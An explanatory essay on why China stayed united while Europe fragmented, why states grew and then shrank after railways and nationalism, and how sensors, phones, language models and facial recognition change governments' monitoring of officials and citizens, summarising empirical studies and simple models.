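The model predicts that an empire facing a one-sided threat will put its capital near the dangerous frontier. In China, either Chang'an (now Xi'an) or Beijing, both in the north, was the capital for 84 percent of the years when the country was united. Only about 4 percent of the Han population lived in the region around Chang'an. Roman emperors also moved away from Rome as threats grew, and Constantine chose Byzantium partly because it was close to both the Danube and the eastern frontier. This evidence supports the claim that rulers placed capitals for defence, but it doesn't show that the threat created the empire, because rulers of a state that had grown large for some other reason would also want their army near the enemy.

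A united state should also have lower taxes. Its ruler can tax some unprotected subjects less to keep them content, which may be cheaper than enlarging the army to protect them. Rival states have to arm against one another anyway. In 1750, tax revenue per head was worth 11.8 grams of silver in China and an average of 58 grams in Europe. But the Qing court's weak control over its officials would produce the same gap, so the figures fit both explanations.

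The third prediction is that population will grow faster in a united region during peace and fall further when its defences fail. Rival states keep larger armies than they would need against outsiders alone, so they protect more of the region. China's population fell by roughly 30 million, or nearly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol invasions. After Rome fell, Europe's population collapsed across the continent only once, because of the Black Death.

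The most direct test of the theory, by Ko and colleagues, uses 203 decades of Chinese history between 220 BC and 1839. Each additional nomadic attack was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the probability that China was united in the same decade, and a rise of 2 points in the next. Because a united China tended to stay united, the small net rise builds up over time, to an estimated 6.3 points per attack, or 8.3 with another method. This effect would be large, since China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks a decade. But the test gives the theory only modest support, because the 6.3 figure depends on a small difference between two opposite effects, and the simple correlation between attacks and unity is close to zero.

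Europe after 1100 is harder for the theory to explain, because the number of states kept rising even though the Viking and Muslim threats had receded. Ko and colleagues accept that other forces, such as independent cities and the Catholic Church, must explain the increase. They argue that outside attacks had broken up Europe early enough for those forces to become established.

### Mountains and farmland

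The best-known alternative is Jared Diamond's "fractured land" hypothesis, that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. Critics reply that China is more mountainous, with a third of China proper above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent of Europe. The location of the mountains may matter more than their extent. China's are mostly in the south and west, around a large fertile plain in the north, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France.

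Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a computer simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. Each hexagon has a terrain, a climate and a crop yield, and starts in 1000 BC as an independent state. The simulation runs to AD 1500 in five-year steps.

Fertile cells are more likely to have border conflicts, and usually with fertile neighbours. If the two cells belong to different states, there is a war. State i defeats state j with probability

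Y_i / [(Y_i + Y_j)(1 + h)]

where Y is the total crop yield of a state's cells and h measures how difficult the terrain or climate is. The winner takes one cell. If the totals are 60 and 20, the larger state wins 75 percent of the time on easy ground. On very rugged ground, where h is 2, it wins 25 percent of the time, the smaller state wins about 8 percent, and otherwise neither gains land. Wars across the sea are rarer than wars on land. Border cells can also secede, especially if they are rugged or their state has a long border.

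The researchers measured unity as 1 divided by Taagepera's effective number of states, so a region under a single government scores 1. Across 30 runs, China's average passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and approached 1 by the end. Europe's was still around 0.2, equivalent to five equal states. They then removed parts of the geography.

| Removed from the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unites, Europe stays divided |
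| Heat and cold as obstacles | China still unites sooner, Europe becomes more united by the end |
| All obstacles, including mountains and seas | China unites first, Europe catches up a few centuries later |
| Differences in crop yields | Almost the same as removing nothing |
| All obstacles and differences in crop yields | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast. They are right about why China united sooner, since the location of its farmland was enough to give it a lead. But in their simulation, farmland alone only delayed European unity, and it took mountains, climate and seas to prevent it. Without those obstacles, an empire from Eastern Europe eventually conquered the west.

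The simulation did worse elsewhere. Early runs produced large states across sub-Saharan Africa. In the Americas, they placed large states in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and the Andes. The results improved after the researchers allowed for tropical disease, Africa's isolation and the slow spread of maize. They chose these corrections after seeing the errors, so the better match is not independent evidence for the model.

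### Where China's unifications began

If the steppe mattered most in uniting China, the unifiers should have come from the northern frontier, where states had to organize against nomads, whereas if farmland mattered most, they should have come from the richest plains.

The historical record supports the steppe explanation here. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, writes that all but one of China's unifications began in the north or northwest, where farming was less productive than in the Yangtze valley. Xi'an was the most common starting point, but in an early version of the simulation only 1 of 49 unifications began near it. In the published version, unifications in the basic model still start in three fertile plains, two of them on the Yangtze. The region around Xi'an becomes a starting point only when the model also includes the effects of the steppe and of the northwest's easily worked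 soil. These additions hardly change how fast China unites, so farmland and terrain may explain why China was united at all, while the steppe may explain why the unifiers usually came from the north.

Turchin also objects that northern Europe is flat from southwestern France to Russia. Russian armies have taken Paris and French armies have taken Moscow, but neither conquest lasted. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that this plain is long and open to attack from several directions, whereas the North China Plain is compact and lies between the Tibetan plateau and the Pacific. Their reply resembles Ko and colleagues' argument about the direction of threats.

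### Why no second Roman empire arose

Rome once dominated Europe, so any explanation based on permanent geography has to account for it. Scheidel argues that Rome benefited from conditions that did not recur. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, estimates that the Roman Republic had about 5 percent of its population under arms in 225 BC, when most farming societies managed less than 1 percent. Rome recruited widely by granting citizenship to outsiders and making allies of other Italian cities. It also won control of the Mediterranean early, when it had few rivals at sea.

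After the western empire fell, its tax system gradually disappeared. Kings came to depend on nobles who had their own land and soldiers, and the Church became a separate source of authority. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the empire would have had to conquer the continent, create a tax system from nothing, and subdue the nobles, the cities and the Church. A new Chinese dynasty, by contrast, could revive the old land tax. Scheidel considers later rulers who might have rebuilt the empire, including Justinian, Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and finds that each would have needed implausibly large changes in events to succeed. Turchin doubts that anyone can judge such alternatives without a mathematical model.

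One version of the simulation partly tests Scheidel's account by starting from the map of AD 250 and letting states collapse at random. Rome never returned after a collapse, but China always started to reunite. The simulation has no nobles, churches or tax systems, so geography alone can produce the outcome Scheidel explains. The institutions he describes could still have made European unity even less likely. The simulation also supports his view that Rome was unusual. Neither better Mediterranean harvests nor a Roman military advantage alone produced anything like the Roman Empire. Together they produced larger Mediterranean empires, but these rarely extended beyond the Alps.

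### Rulers, elites and people

Jia, Roland and Xie (2024), in *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility*, offer a reason why united rule, once established, was more stable in China. They describe a society by how much absolute power the ruler has and how unequal elites and ordinary people are in everyday rights and power. Chinese emperors had more absolute power than European kings, yet Chinese commoners had a better chance of joining the elite, because China filled offices by examination and had few hereditary titles.

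Jia and colleagues argue that these features complement each other. The stronger the ruler's absolute power, the more a balance between elites and people stabilizes his rule, and the more reason he has to promote it. For example, a commoner whose son might become an official has something to lose by joining a nobleman's revolt, particularly if the emperor can take everything from a rebel's family. In a VoxEU column, the three economists report that data on wars and political fragmentation are consistent with their model.

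Their theory is compatible with all the others because it explains how unity lasted more than how it began. It may also help explain why China's periods of division became much shorter after about 1300, which the steppe theory does not explain. By then the examinations had weakened the great aristocratic families. But it had taken a series of united dynasties to build the examination system, so the system was partly a result of unity.

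### India and the Middle East

India does little to settle the argument, because both explanations predict what happened there. Large states repeatedly formed in the north but seldom held the whole subcontinent. Turchin points out that open shrubland connects northern India to the steppe, while the south was sheltered from it. In the simulation, northern India also tends to unite, and heat and the rugged Deccan plateau protect the south.

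The Middle East is a more useful case. In the simulation, deserts and mountains usually keep it from uniting fully, but in reality it had very large empires for most of its history after Assyria. According to a review in Reason, Scheidel thinks empires formed mainly because they were close to steppe and desert. The Middle East fits this view, but it fits Ko and colleagues' theory less well, because fifth-century Persia remained a large state with the Roman Empire to its west and nomads to its east. The region's history suggests that being near the steppe mattered more than being attacked from only one side. This is tentative, since Koyama notes that researchers have studied state formation in India and the Middle East much less than in China and Europe.

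### The same distances, different states

States of very different sizes can exist with the same speed of communication. The simulation doesn't include messages and applies the same rules of war and secession everywhere, yet it usually produces one state in China and several in Europe.

The effect of making distance easier to overcome also depends on whether the threat is one-sided or two-sided. If the army in the earlier example lost strength only half as fast, a single state facing the one-sided threat would still need an army of 40, because its capital is already at the point it has to defend. Under the two-sided threat, the army it needs would fall from 62 to 46 and the cost from 38 to 21, so a single state could now survive on its tax of 30. Two states would still spend less, at 18 in total.

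## Why did states get smaller after railways and telegraphs?

Railways, steamships and telegraphs did not lead to the larger states that Seeley predicted. An explanation has to account for why the average state grew until the 1870s and then shrank, and why empires broke up rapidly after the Second World War.

### Nationalism joined states before it split them

Nationalism, the doctrine that the borders of states should match those of nations, can explain why states first grew and then shrank. In 1816 Germans and Italians lived in dozens of small states. Nationalists wanted to merge them, and by 1871 Germany and Italy had unified. The Habsburg and Ottoman empires each ruled many peoples, and nationalists among them wanted to leave. Both empires finally broke up around the First World War.

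A state may also take a region from a neighbour because its own ethnic group lives there, as Russia took Crimea in 2014. Political scientists call this irredentism. It doesn't affect the average size of states, because the number of states stays the same.

*Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (Cederman, Girardin and Muller-Crepon, 2023) tests the effects of nationalism by comparing maps of ethnic settlement with maps of state borders, for Europe from 1816 and the world from 1886. It measures a state's ethnic diversity as the probability that two random residents belong to different groups. This equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of the groups' population shares, the same sum Taagepera calculated for states' shares of land. A state with groups of 50, 30 and 20 percent scores 0.62. A second index uses the same formula to measure how far state borders divide a single ethnic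 group.

In their later book, Cederman and colleagues estimate that raising a European state's diversity by one standard deviation (0.23) multiplied its yearly risk of losing territory by 1.4 to 1.7. Raising the division of its dominant ethnic group by one standard deviation (0.34) multiplied its chance of gaining territory by 1.9 to 2.9. The effects were smaller in the worldwide data, at 1.2 to 1.3 for losses and 1.3 to 2.3 for gains. All these estimates adjust for a state's area, population, age and terrain.

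Neither index predicted gains or losses in Europe between 1490 and 1790, when rulers redrew borders with little regard for the ethnicity of the people living there. This suggests that diversity alone did not break up states. Diversity threatened them once people believed that each nation should govern itself.

The researchers also classified every border change. The table shows how many followed ethnic lines, out of all changes of each type.

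| Type of change | Europe, 1816–2017 | World, 1886–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Secession (a new state leaves an old one) | 34 of 40 | 133 of 136 |
| Absorption (one state takes over another) | 50 of 61 | 3 of 21 |
| Transfer of land between surviving states | 52 of 105 | 45 of 102 |

The total area of land hardly changes, so the average size of states depends on how many there are. Worldwide, secessions outnumbered absorptions by 115. Cederman and colleagues recalculated the average using only the changes that followed ethnic lines, then only the others. In Europe, the changes along ethnic lines reproduced most of the actual rise and fall, while the others left the average almost flat. Worldwide, the other changes alone would have kept the average rising until the Second World War.

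The figure of 133 out of 136 is weaker evidence for nationalism than it seems, because the researchers call a secession ethnic whenever the new state and the old one have different dominant groups. Almost every colony that left a European empire meets that definition, whether nationalism, war or the cost of empire caused the break.

The location of borders provides better evidence. The researchers laid a grid of 1,096 points over Europe, about 100 km apart, and asked which neighbouring points belonged to different states. An ethnic boundary between two points raised the probability of a state border there by 34 percentage points, after accounting for rivers, watersheds and mountains. But causation could run the other way, because a state's schools can make people on its side of a border more alike. When the researchers used older ethnic maps and accounted for where state borders had been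 25 years earlier, an ethnic boundary still raised the probability by 17 percentage points. Outside Europe, ethnic boundaries helped predict border changes since the 1960s only in Asia.

Governments also changed populations to fit borders. The average diversity of European states fell from above 0.6 in the early nineteenth century to about 0.2 in the early twenty-first, partly because states assimilated, expelled or killed minorities. Cederman and colleagues count 113 campaigns of ethnic cleansing in Europe since 1886, with at least 56 million victims. They argue that fear of losing territory motivated many of these campaigns.

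### Did railways hold states together?

Governments gained better means of controlling their provinces in the same decades that nationalism spread. Many social scientists expected those means to hold states together, largely because railways, schools and military service had helped create a common national identity in France over about a century.

To see whether France was typical, *Railroads, Separatist Mobilization, and Conflict* (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, 2025) combined maps of ethnic settlement with data on the spread of Europe's railways from 1834 to 1922. The study divided Europe into ethnic regions, each the part of a minority's homeland that lay within one state. For every year from 1816 to 1945, it recorded whether a region's people first claimed autonomy or independence through a nationalist organization, started a war of secession, or seceded. It left out Britain and Ireland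 because it had no railway data for England and Wales.

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places that got a railway with changes in places that did not. Suppose the yearly risk of separatism rises from 1 to 3 percent in a region that gets its first line, and from 1 to 1.5 percent in a region that stays unconnected. The estimated effect of the railway is the difference between the two rises, 2 points minus 0.5, or 1.5 points. This estimate is right only if the risk would have risen equally in both regions without the railway. Trends in the two kinds of region were mostly parallel before the railways came, which makes that assumption more believable.

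The average yearly probability of separatist mobilization was 1.1 percent. The first railway raised it by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, so it at least roughly doubled the risk. The effect appeared almost at once, grew after about 35 years and weakened after about 50.

A government might build a railway because it already expects a revolt. In 1863 the Russian government used its new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw to send troops against a Polish revolt. If governments often built railways to prepare for revolts, separatism could have caused railways instead of the reverse.

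To deal with this, the researchers simulated railway networks. Each state received as much new track every year as it had really built, placed to connect as many people as possible given where they lived in 1830. Revolts could not affect where this track went, but the simulation predicted fairly well when real lines would arrive. The researchers then used the simulated network as an instrument, meaning they estimated the effect of railways only from the part of real construction that it predicted. The estimated effect was about as large as before, though less precise. The estimate would still be misleading if densely populated regions were becoming more nationalist for other reasons, such as the growth of their towns and newspapers.

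Railways clearly increased separatist claims and wars. Their estimated effect on successful secessions, however, was small and statistically insignificant with one method, and larger and significant with another. The study is therefore strong evidence that railways increased the demand for smaller states, but weaker evidence that they caused states to break up.

Railways increased separatism most among large minorities and in poor states that collected little tax, mostly the Russian and Ottoman empires and their successor states. Large minorities that mobilized included Poles and Ukrainians in Russia, and Czechs and Hungarians in Austria-Hungary. Very small groups became less separatist after a railway arrived, perhaps because they were unlikely to survive as independent states. The degree of difference between a minority's language and the ruling group's had little clear effect.

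### Reaching a province and connecting it

A railway can link a province to the capital, to the country's large cities, or to other places in the same province. The researchers estimated the effect of each kind of link from travel times over the whole network. Cederman and colleagues report three results:

- **State reach.** Cutting travel time to the capital by one standard deviation lowered the yearly probability of separatist mobilization by 0.45 percentage points.
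- **Internal connections.** Improving travel within the region by one standard deviation raised it by 0.22 points.
- **Market access.** Doubling access to the country's large cities had no clear effect.

These estimates need stronger assumptions than the comparison of regions before and after their first line, because every new line changes travel times in many places at once. But they explain how railways could unite some states and divide others. A direct line to the capital lets the government send troops, inspectors and teachers, while a line between two provincial towns lets activists travel, hold meetings and distribute newspapers. In many minority regions, the first lines probably improved connections between local towns more than connections to the capital.

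People can use a new railway to organize within months, but schools and military service take a generation to change how people see themselves. A government that has little power to tax and police a province may lose control of it before its schools have any effect. This would explain why railways had the largest effect in poor states and why the effect eventually faded.

In general, a technology that helps a government reach its provinces also helps people there organize against it. The outcome depends on whether the government's links to the provinces improve more than the links among the people living there, and on whether the government has the officials and money to use them. The researchers did not test the telegraph separately, and they warn against applying their results to newer technologies without further evidence.

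### Trade can enlarge states and then shrink them

Alesina and colleagues argue that states shrank because freer trade made a large home market less valuable. The number of states rose after 1945 while world trade grew enormously, which is consistent with their theory. Small countries also did well. Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, had the highest income per person in the world in 2000, and Singapore, with 3 million, had the fastest growth between 1960 and 1990.

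This theory fits the period before about 1950 badly, because more trade then went with fewer states. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) counts 125 sovereign states in 1820 but only 54 in 1914, although trade expanded greatly in between. Trade then collapsed between the world wars, and the number of states rose to 76 by 1949.

In the older theory, globalization makes borders easier to cross, but in their explanation it increases the share of goods that people can trade over long distances, so each border hinders more trade. At first, people respond by forming larger states. Eventually those states contain so much disagreement that it becomes worthwhile to split into small states that have their own governments but share the rules of an economic union.

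We can see both effects by adding trade to the line model from earlier. Let τ be the share of goods that people trade over long distances, and β the cost of having a border between two trading partners. In a world of N equal states, a fraction 1 − 1/N of each person's trading partners live abroad. The average person's total cost from disagreement, taxes and borders is

ga/(4N) + kN + τβ(1 − 1/N)

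and it is lowest at

N = √((ga/4 − τβ)/k)

A fall in β raises the number of states, as in the older theory, while a rise in τ lowers it. An economic union removes the border cost but adds a second layer of government. The table uses an assumed cost of 60 per person for this layer and β = 100, with ga = 400 and k = 1 as before.

| Share of goods traded | Best number of states without a union | Cost without a union | Cost with a union of 10 states | Cheaper choice |
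|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 separate states |
| 36% | 8 | 52 | 80 | 8 separate states |
| 64% | 6 | 76 | 80 | 6 separate states |
| 75% | 5 | 85 | 80 | Union of 10 states |

In a model by Gancia and colleagues, the number of states falls from 10 to 6 as trade grows, then jumps back to 10. In another version, where great powers can conquer territory, these powers build empires during an intermediate stage of globalization. The empires collapse once an economic union makes them unnecessary.

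This model fits the broad dates much better than the older one, and the European Union and the World Trade Organization are examples of the unions it predicts. But it was designed to explain a single rise and fall, so matching that history is a weak test. It also fits individual cases less well. India became independent in 1947, before the second great expansion of trade began around 1950, and the Habsburg Empire broke up in 1918 without any economic union to replace it.

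Trade matters less in direct tests than in either model. Cederman and colleagues found that states more open to trade were somewhat more likely to lose territory, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and missing data cut their sample almost in half. The railway results also count against trade as a strong motive. If people stayed in a large state for its market, better access to that market should have made them less separatist, but it didn't. Open trade probably made independence economically viable for people who already wanted it.

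The breakup of the Soviet Union offers a test, within a single country, of the trade-off between size and disagreement that both trade theories build on. *Accounting for the Size of Nations* compares protests in favour of secession across the 184 Soviet provinces and finds strong evidence for the trade-off. Every province faced the same central government at the same time, so worldwide changes in trade or ideas cannot explain why some protested more than others.

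### Did democracy break up large states?

Alesina and Spolaore's model predicts that democratization leads to secessions, because rulers can no longer ignore people far from the capital. Lake and O'Mahony compared several possible causes of the rise and fall in average state size and found that none explained the whole trend. Their best explanation was that federal democracies, which tend to be large, became more common in the nineteenth century, and unitary democracies, which tend to be small, became more common in the twentieth.

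This does not explain why the new democracies of the twentieth century were smaller. Many were small because they had just left an empire, so the breakup came before the new form of government. In the worldwide data of Cederman and colleagues, democracies were no more likely than other states to lose territory, and weak evidence suggested they were more likely to gain it. The Habsburg, Ottoman and Russian empires all lost territory without being democracies. In the railway study, new lines had the strongest effect on separatism in states with low to middling levels of democracy.

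The democratic idea that a government's authority comes from the people may have mattered more than elections did. Once people accept this idea, they can ask which people the authority should come from. A minority can then demand its own state even where nobody has the vote.

### Decolonization and the norm against conquest

The largest wave of new states came from the European colonial empires, starting with India and Pakistan in 1947. Ethnic nationalism explains this wave less well than it explains the breakup of the Habsburg Empire. New states generally kept the borders that colonial administrators had drawn, which often cut through ethnic groups or put many groups together. Anti-colonial movements often united several peoples against a foreign ruler, and these peoples shared a demand for self-government within an existing colony.

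International norms changed at about the same time. According to Cederman and colleagues, the political scientist Ryan Griffiths places the turning point at the end of the Second World War, when governments came to favour self-determination over conquest. Conquest had often eliminated states before then, but very rarely did so afterwards.

A ban on conquest can shrink the average state even if secession becomes no more common. Suppose the world has 100 states, and in each decade ten new ones break away while larger neighbours absorb ten others, so the number stays at 100. If the absorptions stop, there will be 150 states after fifty years, and the average state will be a third smaller. The ban also makes small states safer, so they have less to gain from belonging to a large state with a strong army.

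But the norm came too late to have started the decline. Average size had begun to fall by the end of the nineteenth century, and ethnic diversity already predicted territorial losses before 1945, though more strongly afterwards. The norm also protects large states from breakup, because governments are reluctant to recognize a province that secedes without the consent of the state it is leaving. Most nationalist movements since 1945 have had to settle for autonomy or a share of power within existing borders.

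Nationalism best explains the rise and fall in the size of European states up to 1945, while decolonization and the norm against conquest explain much of the later growth in the number of states worldwide. Trade and economic unions helped small states prosper once they existed. States could shrink even as travel and communication got faster because none of these causes depends on armies or messages becoming slower.

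The norm could also weaken. Russia openly broke it by invading Ukraine in 2022, and Cederman and colleagues write that pressure on it has grown since 2025. Russia has struggled to take territory, which suggests that conquest is still hard even when a government ignores the norm. But if large states began absorbing their neighbours again, the average state could grow without any new technology.

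## Can AI help governments monitor officials and citizens?

Telegraphs and railways brought governments news from their provinces sooner, but did not make officials' reports more truthful. AI might do so, because software can read far more reports than inspectors can and compare them with other records. The evidence so far suggests that automated monitoring works better on officials than on the general population, and that it is more likely to centralize states than to enlarge them.

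Officials and citizens evade monitoring in different ways. An official often produces the records his superiors check, so he can falsify them or win over whoever checks them. Ordinary citizens control few official records, but they can keep quiet, wear a mask or talk in private.

### Pollution sensors in China

Since 2005, China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental results, which gives them a reason to report cleaner air than their cities have. At first, cities collected and reported their own figures. After the government declared a "war on pollution" in 2013, it built a network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations in 367 cities.

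*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution each city reported just before and just after its monitoring became automatic. The switch would not have changed the air itself, so a sudden jump in the figures shows how much officials had been hiding. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, the old reports had shown only about three quarters of the true level. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the old figures had misled residents as well as the central government.

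Once officials could no longer edit the figures easily, they concentrated on the places the sensors covered, which were only part of what the government wanted cleaned up. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to show that pollution near automatic monitors fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas further away. Something similar had happened with rivers. A water monitor measures only pollution from upstream, so officials had reason to be strict with upstream factories and neglect downstream ones, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

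Officials also tampered with the stations, which city environmental bureaus still ran. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, to make it harder for them to form close ties with local officials.

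City governments found another way to influence the firms that ran the monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, compared which firms won ordinary city contracts before and after the reform. The probability that a city had given a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the stations' readings showed cleaner air but satellite measurements didn't change, and the city took less action against polluters within 15 km of a station. By a rough calculation, these deals undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them.

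Yang (2026), in slides discussing *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, accepted that the contracts had increased but was less sure that they were bribes. A city might hire the firm because it already works there. The satellite data average pollution over areas about 10 km across. If a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the station could therefore record cleaner air while the satellite showed no change. Yang also noted that cities used to be able to tamper for free and now have to give the firm a contract, so the reform may have helped even if some firms are corrupt.

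Direct collusion happened in at least one city. In Linfen in 2018, people blocked the sensors' air inlets, sprayed them with water and switched equipment off at night, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the private operator.

Democracies have the same problem. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* reports that a monitor in Jersey City, in the United States, took 33 percent fewer samples on days when the authorities had forecast bad air.

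### Tracking phones in Paraguay

Monitoring can also change how much a government gains from letting people on the spot make decisions. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues tested this in Paraguay (*Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, 2021). About 200 government advisers there visit farmers in rural areas. Each adviser serves about 80 farmers and spends much of the day out of the supervisor's sight. In 2014 the government began giving advisers phones that showed supervisors each adviser's location.

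The researchers asked supervisors which advisers should get a phone, then gave the phones out at random. This let them see how the phones affected both the advisers supervisors had chosen and the others.

On average, giving an adviser a phone raised the share of farmers the adviser had visited in the past week by 6 percentage points, or 22 percent, even though no one's pay depended on it. The whole gain came from the advisers whom supervisors had picked. Their farmers were 15.4 points more likely to have had a visit, while the effect on the others was slightly negative and statistically insignificant. Supervisors evidently knew which advisers were shirking and would respond to being watched.

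That seems to support letting supervisors decide. But the researchers also estimated what the ministry could achieve on its own if it used the experiment's results and data on each adviser's background, abilities and personality to predict who would respond.

| Who decides which advisers get phones | Share of advisers with phones | Rise in share of farmers visited (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75% | 4.8 |
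| Local supervisors | 75% | 7.7 |
| Ministry, using data and the experiment | 70% | 9.0 |

With good enough data, the ministry could choose advisers slightly better than their supervisors did. These estimates come from a statistical model of a small workforce, and the ministry needed an experiment before it could make the predictions. The data also explained little of why supervisors chose the advisers they did, so supervisors still knew things that the ministry didn't. But the ministry only had to predict one result well, and machine learning makes that kind of prediction easier.

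### Village elections in China

A government that can't watch its local officials can ask the people those officials govern to do it. China did this in the 1980s by letting villagers elect their village chairman. About 700,000 village governments ran the daily affairs of nearly a billion people at the time. Peng Zhen, a senior official who supported the elections, said in 1987 that the government could not supervise village officials, "not even if we had 48 hours a day". The Communist Party still appointed each village's Party secretary.

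*The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2022) argues that autocrats allow local elections when their own bureaucracies are weak, and limit them once they can supervise officials directly. The researchers gathered administrative records from 217 villages for 1986 to 2005. Provinces introduced elections in different villages at different times, and the timing was unrelated to earlier conditions in the villages, so the researchers could compare villages that had already voted with those that had not.

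Elections made village chairmen serve villagers better but the central government worse. Annual spending on roads, schools and irrigation from villages' own funds rose by about 166,000 yuan; it averaged 95,000 over the whole period. Villages leased about four hectares less land to businesses, and such leasing was a common source of corruption. But chairmen granted more exemptions from the one-child policy, about one extra per village every ten years, and those who granted more were more likely to win re-election. The central government was also less likely to obtain village land for its projects, though the evidence for this is weaker.

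From 2003 the government took back much of the power it had given away. A national reform stopped villages from raising their own fees. Many county governments then required villages to get permission before spending money, posted university graduates to villages for three-year terms, or sent county officials to spend a day or two there each week.

Counties whose revenue grew faster relative to their economies took more control over villages. The researchers counted how many of four important types of decision, such as reallocating land, the village chairman could sign without the Party secretary. In villages close to the county seat, a typical rise in county revenue (one standard deviation) went with an average drop of about 0.5 in this count. The drop was about a third smaller in more distant villages. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for the size and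 wealth of counties, the economic importance of villages and the promotion prospects of county leaders. A change of national leadership in 2002 probably also contributed, but it can't easily explain why nearby villages lost more autonomy than remote ones in the same county.

This history suggests that if AI makes supervision even cheaper, villages could lose autonomy without any change in a state's territory. China's territory stayed the same throughout, but villages made a larger share of their own decisions when the state was poor and a smaller share when it could afford to watch them. Remote villages kept more autonomy because officials had to travel to supervise them. Software that reads village accounts costs the same to run however remote the village is, so it could remove part of the protection that distance gave.

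### What language models add

The sensors, the phones and most of the changes in Chinese villages came before modern language models. A sensor measures a few quantities and a phone reports a location, but much of what a government needs to know about its officials is in contracts, accounts, case files and complaints. Until recently only people could read these documents, and governments never had enough people to read them all. The two Qing emperors who invited petitions against corrupt officials gave up because they received more petitions than they could investigate.

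A language model can read every petition, group those about the same magistrate, and compare them with his accounts. It can also transcribe and search recorded speech, such as calls to a complaints line. Fisman and colleagues found the suspicious pollution contracts by combining procurement records, station readings and satellite data. A government could use AI to make such comparisons for every city every week. In 2024 China's procurement database limited public access to the last three years of contracts, which may make this harder for outsiders.

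In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) makes a similar argument about democracies. Courts and legislatures struggle to supervise expert agencies because the agencies' records are too long and technical. A recent revision of the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 public comments and produced a 200-page explanation. AI could let judges, legislators and the public search such a record and question its assumptions with little effort.

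American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". These figures show how quickly agencies are adopting AI, but they don't measure whether it catches more fraud or mistakes than human inspectors do. The best measurements of how cheaper monitoring affects officials still come from sensors and phones.

Officials can also use language models to generate a year of consistent false accounts in minutes, where they once had to invent them by hand. An auditor who has only those accounts may be worse off than before. AI therefore helps the central government most when its auditors can compare an official's records with records he does not control, such as bank transfers or satellite images.

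### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence on monitoring citizens also comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought. Public security agencies had signed about 28,000 contracts with facial-recognition firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

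Places that had unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. Because the police buy it where they expect trouble, comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it reduces unrest. The researchers instead looked at what happened during weather that makes unrest more likely. This weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result is unlikely to reflect only how rich or modern a place was.

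Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer people afterwards and moved towards more skilled desk jobs. The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software and was three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys the technology to control unrest at home can therefore make surveillance cheaper for governments elsewhere.

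The study measures reported unrest, so its results may partly reflect police forces that buy cameras also getting better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, show very similar levels of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, so they don't cover the protests against pandemic controls that spread across the country in 2022.

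### Missed threats and false alarms

Facial recognition is most useful when the police already know whom they want. Cameras in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone in 2019. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding a known person, but argue that it is much worse at searching a whole population for people who might cause trouble later.

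In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only one in a thousand of the people on the list is a threat. In general, the share of flagged people who are real threats is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of threats in the population, s is the chance that the system flags a real threat, and f is the chance that it flags an innocent person. When b is tiny, even a small f produces a list made up almost entirely of innocent people.

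A government can reduce one kind of error by making the system stricter or more lenient, but this increases the other kind. The table uses invented error rates for the same million people.

| Setting | Threats flagged (of 10) | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per threat flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags people easily | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Intermediate | 9 | 10,000 | about 1,100 |
| Flags people rarely | 5 | 100 | 20 |

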